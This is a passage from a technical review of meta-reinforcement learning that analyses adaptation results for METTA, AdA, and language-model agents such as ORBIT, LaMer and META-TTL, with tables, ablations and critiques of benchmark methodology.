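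$$\mathcal{M}_t=\mathcal{M}_{t-1}-\eta_t\,\nabla_{\mathcal{M}}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert f_{\mathcal{M}}(\mathbf{k}_t)-\mathbf{v}_t\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_t$ denotes the memory network's weights and $\eta_t$ the step size. The memory network returns to its starting weights after every trial, but the agent keeps a summary of each trial, which an attention layer looks up in later trials. All the agent's other weights stay fixed on a new task. This still fits the definition of learning through memory, although the distinction between memory and weights is less clear than in AdA.

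METTA's strongest results come from Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Two Meta-World test suites, ML10 and ML45, hold out whole families of tasks from training. METTA succeeded in more than half of its attempts on these families, and its lead on these tests reached about 40 percentage points. RL² generalised much less well. METTA was trained on episodes of five trials and tested on episodes of 25.

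This result may reflect generalisation more than adaptation. In ML10 and ML45 the robot sees its goal's position, and the objects and goal can move between trials. Only the task family stays the same throughout an episode, so an agent has less to learn from one trial to the next than in XLand.

ML1 Push is a better test of adaptation because the goal's position is hidden. METTA does not receive its trial budget as an input, so its first-trial score can serve as its zero-shot score. When the researchers switched off the memory's gradient steps, first-trial success fell substantially. Success rose over later trials as summaries accumulated, but in the 25th trial it was still below the full agent's. The within-trial memory therefore raises the zero-shot score, and the summaries cannot fully replace it.

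The summaries also help. Without them, success on the held-out ML10 families stayed at around 0.3. In mazes where only the goal gives a reward, the versions without summaries had near-zero success on held-out tasks for the first half million training steps, while those with summaries started improving much earlier.

*METTA* also compares several kinds of within-trial memory. All of them learned the ML10 training tasks, and the difference showed only on the held-out tasks, where a plain recurrent network and Mamba, a newer recurrent design, did worse than the memory that learns.

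The maze experiments show how the agents explore:

| Agent | Share of the maze visited | Overlap between consecutive trials | Steps per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.45 | 0.79 | 195 |
| ECET | 0.25 | 0.94 | 427 |
| TrMRL | 0.33 | 1.00 | 373 |

A trial ends at the goal or after 500 steps. The overlap is the number of cells visited in both trials divided by the number visited in either. An agent should have a low overlap while it is still searching but repeat its route once it has found the goal, so the overlap alone is hard to interpret. The wider search and the shorter trials are better evidence that METTA explores well.

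In HalfCheetahVel, where the target speed is unknown, METTA's returns hardly change after the first trial, so any advantage it has over RL² must be mainly in its zero-shot score.

The researchers ran the competing methods with their default settings and gave every method the same limited amount of training experience. Limited experience favours methods that learn quickly, and the others might catch up with longer training or better settings.

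Long memories can also be too slow for a robot. With 25 trials of 500 steps each, ECET, which uses Transformers both within and across trials, took 105 milliseconds per decision on the researchers' hardware, more than the 100 available to a robot that acts ten times a second. METTA's within-trial memory took about 2 milliseconds however long the history was, though the Transformer agents were faster with very short histories.

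### Training tasks

Choosing AdA's training tasks with prioritised level replay or the simpler filter gave much higher median zero-shot and few-shot scores than sampling them at random. Prioritised level replay did better than the filter, especially with many trials. This may be because the filter discards tasks that AdA can solve only after several trials, and these are good practice for adapting.

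Both methods selected simple tasks first and harder ones, such as tasks with more rules, later. The tasks got harder because AdA became more capable, although neither method explicitly selects for difficulty.

Bauer and colleagues also tried other measures of a task's usefulness. One was how much AdA's choice of action changed when its prediction of the next state turned out to be wrong. The agent trained with this measure did as well with 13 trials as the one trained with the standard measure, which is based on errors in expected reward, but its zero-shot score was lower. Its adaptation gain was therefore larger, although it did no better at any number of trials compared.

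#### Variety matters more than the number of tasks

AdA scored higher when trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks than on a pool of 200 million, particularly at the 20th percentile. The gain was larger for a network with 75 million Transformer parameters than for one with 23 million. Bauer and colleagues take this as a sign that large networks overfit a small pool more easily.

Even the small pool, however, held far more tasks than an agent could play. The agents trained for 25 billion steps and played each selected task for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps, so each task took at least 2,250 steps. An agent could therefore have practised on at most about 11 million tasks, less than 6% of the small pool. The small pool combines 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, while the large one combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, so an agent training on the small pool meets the same worlds and games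 far more often. The benefit therefore probably comes from the greater variety of worlds and games, not from the number of combinations. The experiment changed the number of worlds and the number of games together, so it does not show which matters more.

A related experiment replaced the varied worlds with an empty room in which only the starting positions of the objects changed. It had slightly more tasks than the comparison set, but they were much less diverse. Performance in the empty room fell when the network grew beyond 42 million Transformer parameters, whereas performance with varied worlds was still rising at 75 million. This is weak evidence that simple tasks limit the value of a larger network, because the fall was seen in only one larger network, and the two sets of agents had different teachers and took different tests.

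Ordinary agents benefit from more training levels as well. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of Coinrun, a Procgen game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The more levels the agent trained on, the better it performed zero-shot on new ones.

Training on many tasks does not make up for leaving out some kinds of task. Nikulin and colleagues' agents, for example, scored poorly on types of goal they had not seen in training. AdA's main test could not have revealed such a gap.

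### Network size, teachers and the amount of training

Larger versions of AdA scored higher with both one trial and many. Bauer and colleagues trained seven sizes for 75 billion steps each, and the largest had about 40 times as many Transformer parameters as the smallest. Size had a particularly strong effect on the 20th-percentile score, so the larger networks adapted on a wider range of tasks. The logarithmic axis used to plot the scores makes gains at low scores look smaller, so it cannot explain this effect.

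For a fixed amount of compute, however, performance peaked at about 57 million Transformer parameters, not at the largest size. In this comparison, the smallest network trained for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion. Since AdA learns from its teacher for the first 4 billion steps, the largest network trained independently for only about 1 billion.

The result also depends on how the researchers count compute. For the largest network, choosing an action took about 27 billion operations per step, while learning from that step took only 4 billion. Bauer and colleagues suspect that their software chose actions inefficiently. When they counted only the operations used for learning, larger networks were still better, but by a smaller margin, so whether a larger network is worth the extra compute may depend on the software.

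#### Learning from a teacher

Using a larger network helped only when it was trained with a teacher. After 22 billion steps without one, the network with 265 million Transformer parameters did much worse than the one with 23 million. When training used a 23-million-parameter teacher for the first 4 billion steps, the larger network did better.

This comparison leaves out the teacher's own training, so the students benefited indirectly from much more experience. A second experiment included the teacher's 25 billion steps in the student's total and gave both networks 23 million Transformer parameters. With 13 trials, the student still did much better than an agent trained from scratch for the same total number of steps, and its advantage was greatest at the 20th percentile. A third generation, taught by the second, improved again but by less. A teacher therefore does more than save training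 time, which fits the researchers' suspicion that networks form poor representations early in training.

#### A trillion steps

Nikulin and colleagues trained RL² in XLand-MiniGrid on four sets of a million tasks each, and its returns were far from optimal, particularly at the 20th percentile. Extending training on the most diverse set to one trillion steps, ten times as many as in AdA's main run, did not significantly improve performance.

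Such a run is possible because the simulator is very fast. Training in the simplest tasks reached almost six million steps a second on several GPUs, whereas AdA averaged about 41,000 steps a second over the four weeks it trained after its teacher's training ended.

The agent was much simpler than AdA. It used a plain recurrent network for memory, and it had to discover the goal as well as the rules. Its failure is consistent with the finding that a plain recurrent network cannot adapt in XLand, but does not show that AdA's method would fail on these tasks. Training an agent with attention, a curriculum and a teacher in XLand-MiniGrid would test that, and other researchers could repeat the experiment.

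### Longer training episodes

AdA stops improving after about 13 trials when its training episodes have at most six trials. When Bauer and colleagues raised the maximum to 24, the agent's 20th percentile score in later trials rose considerably, and it could keep adapting for more than 30 minutes of play.

Storing only every fourth summary of recent events extended a Transformer's memory from 1,800 to 7,200 steps without storing more activations. A recurrent network produced these summaries at every step. The longer memory helped when training episodes were long, but not when they had six trials or fewer.

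This result is consistent with the earlier finding that longer memories help even with short training episodes, because the two experiments lengthened the memory in different ways. The earlier one stored more activations, which gave the agent more detail about events it could already remember. This one stored the same number over a longer period, but remembering further back was no use in training because an episode of six trials never lasts longer than 1,800 steps.

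Longer training episodes mainly improve performance when the agent gets many trials, so they would be of little use to an agent that gets only two or three.

### How far these comparisons reach

Because Bauer and colleagues trained each variant only once, only the large differences are convincing, such as the failure of the plain recurrent network. The settings also differ between experiments, and the researchers warn against comparing scores across them. The memory-length experiment, for example, used a network with 23 million Transformer parameters, the pool of 200 million tasks, the simple filter and 25 billion steps. The finished single-player agent had 169 million parameters and used the pool of 25 billion tasks, prioritised level replay and 100 billion steps. The benefit of a longer memory might be smaller or larger for that agent. The improvements also can't be added together, because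 some depend on others. For example, the gain from a larger network depends on the teacher.

XLand is not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments or try other combinations. This is partly why the results of Nikulin and colleagues and of METTA are useful, although neither tests AdA's whole design.

### AdA and human players

AdA's claim to "human-timescale" adaptation is based on a study in which 100 people played the 30 single-player hand-written tasks, each with one trial budget per task. The players first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the general rules of XLand. Technical problems such as lost internet connections prevented 3.4% of the 3,000 episodes, but every combination of task and budget still had at least 17 episodes.

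Before each trial, players had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules. They saw the world at 800 × 600 pixels, compared with 96 × 72 for AdA, but some had lag.

The median scores of both AdA and the human players rose with the number of trials. Bauer and colleagues report that AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the human players' on most tasks, especially over the first few trials. This is good evidence that AdA and people need a similar number of attempts to improve on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about which is better, because of the lag, the different controls and the small number of tasks, and because the same tasks were also used to choose AdA's training settings.

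A few tasks defeated only one side. Spacer Tool, the tool-use task mentioned earlier, was too hard for AdA but not for people.

AdA could solve Small Workstation with all the rules visible, but people could not. The player has to combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any of them over the edge. Since the rules are visible, people probably struggled to control the objects with a mouse and keyboard, so the task is weak evidence of who learns faster.

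The comparison covers only the time spent on each new task. AdA makes 7.5 decisions per second, so its 100 billion training steps correspond to more than 400 years of continuous play. People brought a lifetime of experience with real objects, but had only the practice tasks to learn how XLand works.

### Fine-tuning instead of meta-learning

The main alternative to adapting through memory is fine-tuning, which *Vintix* (2025) calls the "in-weights" approach. Ordinary training on many tasks followed by fine-tuning is simpler than meta-learning, so it would be preferable if it worked as well.

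Mandi and colleagues argue that multi-task training followed by fine-tuning often works as well as meta-reinforcement learning on new tasks. They criticise most tests of meta-reinforcement learning for using variations of one task, such as running forwards or backwards, instead of different tasks. They compared multi-task training plus fine-tuning with three meta-learning methods: RL², Reptile and PEARL. Reptile learns starting weights that are easy to fine-tune, while PEARL keeps its weights fixed on a new task and summarises recent experience as input to the policy.

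| Benchmark | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Result of fine-tuning a multi-task agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun | Up to 10,000 levels | 20 levels | Better than Reptile and RL² |
| RLBench (robot arm) | 10 tasks | 5 tasks, one at a time | As good as Reptile, much better than PEARL |
| Atari | Up to 10 games | 5 games | No consistent advantage over training from scratch |

The researchers included RL² only in Coinrun because it did not suit the learning algorithms they used on the other two benchmarks. It did not improve on the new levels, even after playing each for 2 million steps. The study's evidence against memory-based agents like AdA therefore comes from a single game, supported by PEARL's failure to adapt on the other two benchmarks.

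#### Why the results differ from AdA's

Mandi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that an agent can recognise from a single observation, as a player can tell Pong from Breakout at a glance, so the agents had little reason to use their memory. They suspect that this explains PEARL's failure. An agent that never has to consult its past experience to find out which task it is in does not learn to do so. XLand has many tasks that look identical at the start and differ only in their hidden rules, which gives agents trained there a strong incentive to remember.

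The two approaches also used very different amounts of experience. Fine-tuning in Coinrun took 2 million steps per level, about 500 times as many as AdA uses in thirteen of its longest trials. A method that works with that much experience can still be useless to an agent that has only five attempts. A recurrent network's memory is also poorly suited to collecting evidence over millions of steps.

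The number of training tasks also differs. Ten robot tasks or ten Atari games may be too few to learn a general way of exploring, and Mandi and colleagues mention their small number of tasks as a limitation. Having few tasks also affects fine-tuning, which did not reliably beat training from scratch on Atari.

The study therefore does not refute AdA's results, but it rightly recommends including a fine-tuned multi-task agent as a baseline. METTA meets part of the challenge by succeeding on unseen families of robot tasks. Its baselines include MAML, a meta-learning method that fine-tunes its weights, but not an ordinary multi-task agent with fine-tuning. Bauer and colleagues fine-tuned AdA, but it had already learned to adapt through memory.

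The missing experiment for AdA is a comparison with fine-tuning. It could take the single-trial baseline, which is already a multi-task agent, fine-tune it on each new task, and plot its score and AdA's against the number of steps. AdA would probably lead after a few trials and the fine-tuned agent after millions of steps. Users could use the point where the curves cross to choose the method that suits the number of attempts available. Hoppmann and Scholz note that papers on meta-learning often illustrate their performance measures without defining them mathematically, which makes fair comparisons of this kind harder.

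Some newer methods combine the two approaches. In *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent first derives a representation of the new task from a description and a small set of recorded experience. A few gradient steps then adjust a small set of parameters, at most 1% of the number in the underlying language model, and the agent continues to adapt as it acts. The paper calls this setting "few-shot", but its results are not comparable with AdA's few-shot scores because the agent does not collect the recorded experience itself and some of its weights change.

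## Language-model agents tested over repeated attempts

Since late 2025, several research groups have trained language models in much the same way as AdA, on episodes of several trials at one task. The model's context window, the text it can read at one time, holds the record of earlier trials and so serves as its memory. Unlike AdA, a language model starts with knowledge from pretraining on huge amounts of text, so it can read a game's rules before its first move. (Most of the papers below call a single attempt an "episode".)

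### ORBIT

The closest counterpart to AdA's training is ORBIT, which *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* introduced in February 2026. ORBIT trains open-weight Qwen3 models on five games and tests them on two others:

| Game | Use | What is hidden | Most moves per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Training | How often the opponent plays each move | 5 |
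| Minesweeper | Training | The positions of the mines | 8 |
| Hangman | Training | A word | 10 |
| Wordle | Training | A word | 10 |
| Blackjack | Training | The cards in the deck | 4 |
| Maze | Test | The map | 9 |
| Mastermind | Test | A three-digit code | 3 |

Each training game has 512 instances (such as different words or boards) and each test game has 256. Every episode has three trials, mainly because the models' context window holds only about 32,000 tokens (pieces of words).

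An episode's reward is the number of its three trials in which the model succeeds. For each instance, the model plays four separate episodes, and the learning algorithm, GRPO, compares their rewards. If the episodes have 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes, the average is 1, so training makes the choices in the last episode more likely and those in the first less likely. The choices made more likely include those in trial 1 that earned no reward themselves but led to later successes.

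The researchers also trained a single-trial baseline on the same games, then gave it three trials with the record of earlier ones. These are the success rates in the third trial for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Single trials | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The advantage over single-trial training is 0.38 in Mastermind and 0.10 in Maze. If the model played each instance once, the standard error of these differences is about 0.04, so the evidence for an advantage is strong in Mastermind and moderate in Maze. This standard error does not include variation between training runs.

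#### What the Mastermind result proves

The Mastermind code consists of three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 120 possible codes. After each guess, the player learns how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the code. Without information from earlier trials, even a perfect player can find at most 57 of the 120 codes in three guesses:

- The first guess can be right for only one code.
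- A wrong first guess can get eight different answers, and the second guess can be right for one code after each, which adds 8.
- Counting the third guesses in the same way adds at most 48.

A player without memory therefore cannot succeed more than 47.5% of the time on average. ORBIT's 59% is well above this limit, so the model must be using information from earlier trials.

However, ORBIT may not be using much of the information from earlier trials. A model that succeeds in 26% of fresh attempts, repeats any code that has already won, and otherwise starts again from nothing would have a third-trial success rate of 1 − 0.74³, or about 59%. A player who also learned from failed trials would have feedback on six guesses by then, which is enough to work out the code. ORBIT's success rate in the third trial after two failures would show whether it also learns from failed trials.

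After failing the first trial, ORBIT visited an average of 4.69 new states in the second, compared with 4.11 for the single-trial baseline and 1.64 for the untrained model. Most of the increase over the untrained model therefore came with ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison is imperfect because the models fail on different instances, and the better model's failures are probably on harder ones.

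#### Did the largest model explore more, or get worse?

Larger versions of ORBIT gained most in the third trial, but the 14-billion-parameter model could do worse in the first, perhaps because it was gathering information. In Mastermind, information gathering could explain only a small drop, because a guess that narrows down the code usually also improves the chance of finding it. Training on three-trial episodes may instead have damaged the model's zero-shot ability.

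Besides telling the model that it has only one attempt, a tester could check how useful its first trial is to another model. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, in which one agent starts a series of games and a second agent takes over with the full record. In ORBIT, the 14-billion-parameter model would play trial 1 and the 8-billion-parameter model would play trials 2 and 3. If the smaller model did better after the larger model's first trial than after its own, the larger model would have gathered more useful information. This would be especially convincing if the larger model had also won trial 1 less often than the smaller one, since a win gives the next player the answer.

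Mittal and colleagues used this test on two versions of Qwen3-8B, one they had trained on whole series of games and one they had trained on single games. The models had to guess hidden numbers in ten successive games, with the numbers always drawn from the same small set. Replacing the single-game version with the series version raised the reward in the remaining games by 1% to 17% when the switch was made for the first player, and by 13% to 30% when it was made for the second. Training on series had mainly taught the model to use information. The game left little room to improve at gathering it, since any player who guesses a number learns what it was.

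#### Comparisons with commercial models

After training with ORBIT, the 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2 (the 11 December 2025 version, with high reasoning effort) across the two test games. This shows that a small model can catch up with a much stronger general model on this skill. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the result does not show how the small model would compare with the best models of late 2026.

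Mittal and colleagues reported in June 2026 that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to adapt in the study's games. When the hidden number was always one of the same three, the models still began each new game by searching the whole range. The researchers had not told the models in the prompt that the games were connected. The models' developers now have newer, stronger models, and the finding may not hold for those.

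### LaMer: learning or just trying again?

LaMer, from *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (December 2025), also trains on three trials per task, but an episode ends as soon as one succeeds. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next trial. Training rewards the reflection according to how well that trial goes. The return for an action at step $t$ of trial $i$ is

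$$G_t^{(i)}=g_t^{(i)}+\sum_{j=i+1}^{3}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,g_0^{(j)},$$

where $g_t^{(i)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the trial, $g_0^{(j)}$ is the discounted reward of the whole of trial $j$, and $\gamma$ is the discount from one trial to the next. The usual value of $\gamma$ is 0.6. A success earns 10 points, so success in trial 2 adds up to 6 points to the return of the actions in trial 1. This setting worked best in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and in the simulated online shop Webshop, while 0.9, which encourages more exploration, worked best in Minesweeper.

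The researchers used Qwen3-4B and compared LaMer with the same model trained on single trials, using the same number of trials for each update. LaMer solved more tasks within three attempts, but that measure can rise without any learning. The published figures also make it possible to calculate how often each agent succeeds on the tasks it has not yet solved:

| Game and training | Trial 1 | Trial 2, after a failure | Trial 3, after two failures |
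|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, single trials | 42% | 3% | 1% |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Minesweeper, single trials | 52% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Minesweeper, LaMer | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Webshop, single trials | 73% | 5% | 2% |
| Webshop, LaMer | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rate falls from trial to trial in every row, but LaMer may still be learning, because the tasks that remain are harder on average. Its lead in trials 2 and 3 doesn't prove that it learns, because its play was also more varied than the single-trial agent's, which would help it on a second attempt even with an empty memory. The single-trial agent had no memory in this comparison and tended to play in much the same way each time, so it often repeated its mistakes.

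Ordinary training can also raise this kind of score. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave models many independent attempts at each task and counted the tasks they solved at least once. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more tasks than their untrained versions as the number of attempts grew, under three learning algorithms. The attempts shared no memory, so the improvement could not have come from learning from one attempt to the next.

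The missing control is to run LaMer three times with an empty memory each time. If it solved almost as many tasks this way, variety among its attempts would explain most of its lead. Minesweeper and Webshop would be the best environments for this test because they hide information that a failed trial can reveal. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible from the start, so the agent learns from a failure only that one plan did not work.

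The contents of the memory matter during training. An agent that kept only its reflections solved 80.5% of the Minesweeper boards within three attempts, compared with 69.5% for one that kept only the record of its moves and 74.4% for one that kept both. The researchers suggest that reflections alone give the model shorter and more focused guidance.

#### The cost in zero-shot performance

LaMer's first-trial success rate was 7.9 percentage points below the single-trial agent's in Minesweeper and 5.6 points below it in Webshop. The first-trial prompts do not say that more attempts may follow, so these are also LaMer's zero-shot scores, the ones it would get if it had only one attempt.

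LaMer does not always do worse in the first trial. In Sokoban, the two agents did about equally well. When the experiment was repeated with Llama-3.1-8B, LaMer had higher first-trial success in both games tested (48% against 39% in Minesweeper). Adding the number of remaining attempts to the prompt, and training on some one-trial episodes, might remove the first-trial disadvantage where it does occur.

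### META-TTL: learning how to update the agent

ORBIT and LaMer change the weights of the model that plays. *META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps all weights fixed. One model, the actor, plays the game, and after each trial a second model reads the record and rewrites the actor's prompt. Training improves the second model's written instructions, called the meta-prompt.

The training program runs an episode, asks a language model to find faults in the updates, and has it propose a new meta-prompt. The program keeps the new version if that version performs better on validation tasks. After 12 to 15 rounds, which cost about $30 to $70 per benchmark, the meta-prompt stops changing. The final versions contain general advice, such as keeping what has worked and testing uncertain ideas where failure would do little harm.

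Lou and colleagues score each episode with a weighted average in which later trials count more:

$$\text{W-AUC}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} i\,s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the reward in trial $i$ divided by the highest achievable reward. In the earlier example of three agents with the same total over five trials, the one that rises from 0.2 to 0.9 now gets 0.72, the constant one 0.60 and the declining one 0.48. Improvement therefore raises the result, but an agent that scores 0.72 in every trial gets the same result as the one that improves.

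In the main experiments, the actor was Gemini 3 Flash and the second model was GPT-5, both since superseded. Episodes had six trials in Jericho, a collection of text adventures, and three in the other two benchmarks. The most useful comparison is with the same pair of models using an untrained meta-prompt:

| Held-out tasks | No updates | Untrained meta-prompt | META-TTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Jericho games | 0.228 | 0.286 | 0.414 |
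| Two websites (WebArena-Lite) | 0.694 | 0.722 | 0.766 |
| Telecom customer service (τ²-bench) | 0.272 | 0.433 | 0.583 |

Training the meta-prompt improved the score in all three cases, by a wide margin in Jericho and customer service. The Jericho average covers only three games, and their results differed widely. META-TTL raised the score from 0.184 to 0.522 in Library, but only from 0.356 to 0.427 in Zork 3, where another method, EvoTest, scored 0.423.

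The updates begin only after the first trial, so META-TTL cannot change the agent's zero-shot score, and its advantage must come from later trials. Per-trial curves show that its lead in Jericho grows over the episode.

### Keeping experience in context or in weights

An agent can also learn from its attempts by changing its weights during the test. Lou and colleagues compared the two approaches in Jericho with Qwen3-8B. On the held-out games, META-TTL scored 0.201, while three methods that update the weights scored between 0.092 and 0.157. The gap is not surprising, because six trials with few rewards provide little data for weight updates. The comparison also somewhat favours META-TTL, because META-TTL used a meta-prompt from the experiments with larger models.

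Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, in November 2026. Their agent, Qwen3.5-9B, works through a series of tasks in one environment, such as repairs to the same software or queries to the same database. They used four environments and 109 tasks, and ran each series in five orders. The agent makes 16 parallel attempts at each new task, and only these count towards its score. Before the next task, it learns from them by keeping records in its context, updating its weights with GRPO, or both.

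The success rates below use the best of four rules for keeping records. Under this rule, the agent keeps one successful attempt per task until its allowance is full:

| Environment | No learning | Context only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
| File management | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
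| Database queries | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Context was the better single method by a wide margin, except in the database tasks. The further gain from combining it with weight updates is less certain, because it is only 2.2 points here and the standard errors of the two averages are 1.0 and 1.3 points. However, adding weight updates raised the average under all four rules, in one case by 6.3 points.

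With records in its context, the agent also looked things up less often, which saved time but sometimes led it to skip checks that the new task required. In all 16 attempts at the last database task of one series, it submitted an answer without first running a query. Updating the agent's weights restored much of this checking. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that they have not shown that the extra checks caused the higher success rate.

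Unlike a few-shot score, these results measure transfer between tasks, because the agent has previously attempted only related tasks and not the one it is scored on. The study therefore does not show whether context or weights would work better for repeated attempts at one task.

#### Moving experience from context to weights

An agent loses the experience in its context when the context is cleared. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) transferred this experience to the model's weights. They trained a model without records of that experience to choose the same actions as a copy that had them in context. On 749 software tasks, the original model succeeded 5.3% of the time on a single attempt and 76.4% with its records of the same task in context. After this training, it succeeded 51.4% of the time without the records. Ordinary training on the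 recorded actions raised success to only 8.0%.

The large gain from the records does not measure adaptation in AdA's sense, because the agent kept working on the same files from one attempt to the next. The researchers also describe keeping a successful attempt in the record, which the model could largely copy. Their tests on six text adventures are closer to AdA's because the game resets between trials. The average score rose from 18.5 to 45.6 with the records in context, and was still 43.8 after the transfer.

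### What "unseen" means for a pretrained model

ORBIT's reinforcement learning did not include Maze or Mastermind, but the underlying model's pretraining probably covered both. Books and websites explain the rules and strategy of Mastermind, and some of them were almost certainly in the pretraining data. AdA had no comparable source of knowledge about XLand. The model's prior knowledge weakens the claim that ORBIT can learn an unfamiliar kind of game, because the reinforcement learning may instead have taught it to apply strategies it already knew. The evidence that ORBIT carries information between trials still holds, since pretraining cannot reveal the code used in a particular game.

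The training games can provide similar help. In both Wordle and Mastermind, the player looks for a hidden sequence and learns after each guess which parts are right, so training on Wordle covers most of what Mastermind requires. This may partly explain why ORBIT's advantage over single-trial training is much larger in Mastermind than in Maze, although the single-trial baseline was also trained on Wordle and did not benefit.

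Contamination is a greater risk in Jericho because its games are fixed. Complete solutions to Zork have been available for decades, and a model could recall a puzzle's solution instead of working it out. In META-TTL, GPT-5 could pass such knowledge to the actor when it rewrites the prompt. The comparison with an untrained meta-prompt reduces this concern, since GPT-5 had the same knowledge in both conditions, but a better meta-prompt might also lead GPT-5 to use more of it. Only three of the six Jericho games are held out, since the three that Lou and colleagues call "in-distribution" are the training games themselves.

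Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, train a model to write better instructions for an agent after seeing it attempt a few tasks. They withhold whole types of task from training, because a model tested on new instances of a familiar type could simply memorise good instructions for that type. Their trained models beat an untrained one on most of the withheld types, in a text-based household and in small grid worlds. LaMer, trained on four types of household chore, also did well on a type it had not practised, cooling an object. It succeeded on 81% of these tasks, compared with 58% for the single-trial agent.

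Newer evidence suggests that transfer to entirely new games can be weak. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on series of three games and tested it on a fourth, holding out each of four games in turn. On the held-out games, its total reward was on average only 14% higher than the untrained model's. In the number-guessing game, it rose from 2.97 to 3.57, compared with 7.92 when that game was part of the training. Most of what the model learned therefore seems specific to the games it practised.

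Testers can reduce contamination by inventing rules. For example, a version of Mastermind could swap the meanings of the two kinds of feedback without telling the player, so the model would have to discover a rule that contradicts what it has read. XLand does this on a large scale with hidden production rules, and a text game could use similar ones.

### Few trials and average scores

Three trials are enough to show that an agent improves, but not how much it could improve with more. AdA's scores kept rising for many more than three trials, and some of its design choices mattered mainly in later trials. ORBIT proposes longer episodes as a next step, which would need a larger context window or a separate memory.

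All these studies report average success, so a rate of 0.55 in Maze could mean that ORBIT always solves 55% of the mazes and never solves the rest, or that it solves each maze about 55% of the time. This ambiguity matters less in Mastermind, because every code is about equally hard to find.

A single attempt scores only 0 or 1, so to get a useful 20th percentile score, the tester would have to repeat each instance, starting each episode with an empty memory, and average the results. With 20 repetitions, the 256 mazes would take 5,120 episodes, or 15,360 trials of at most nine moves each.
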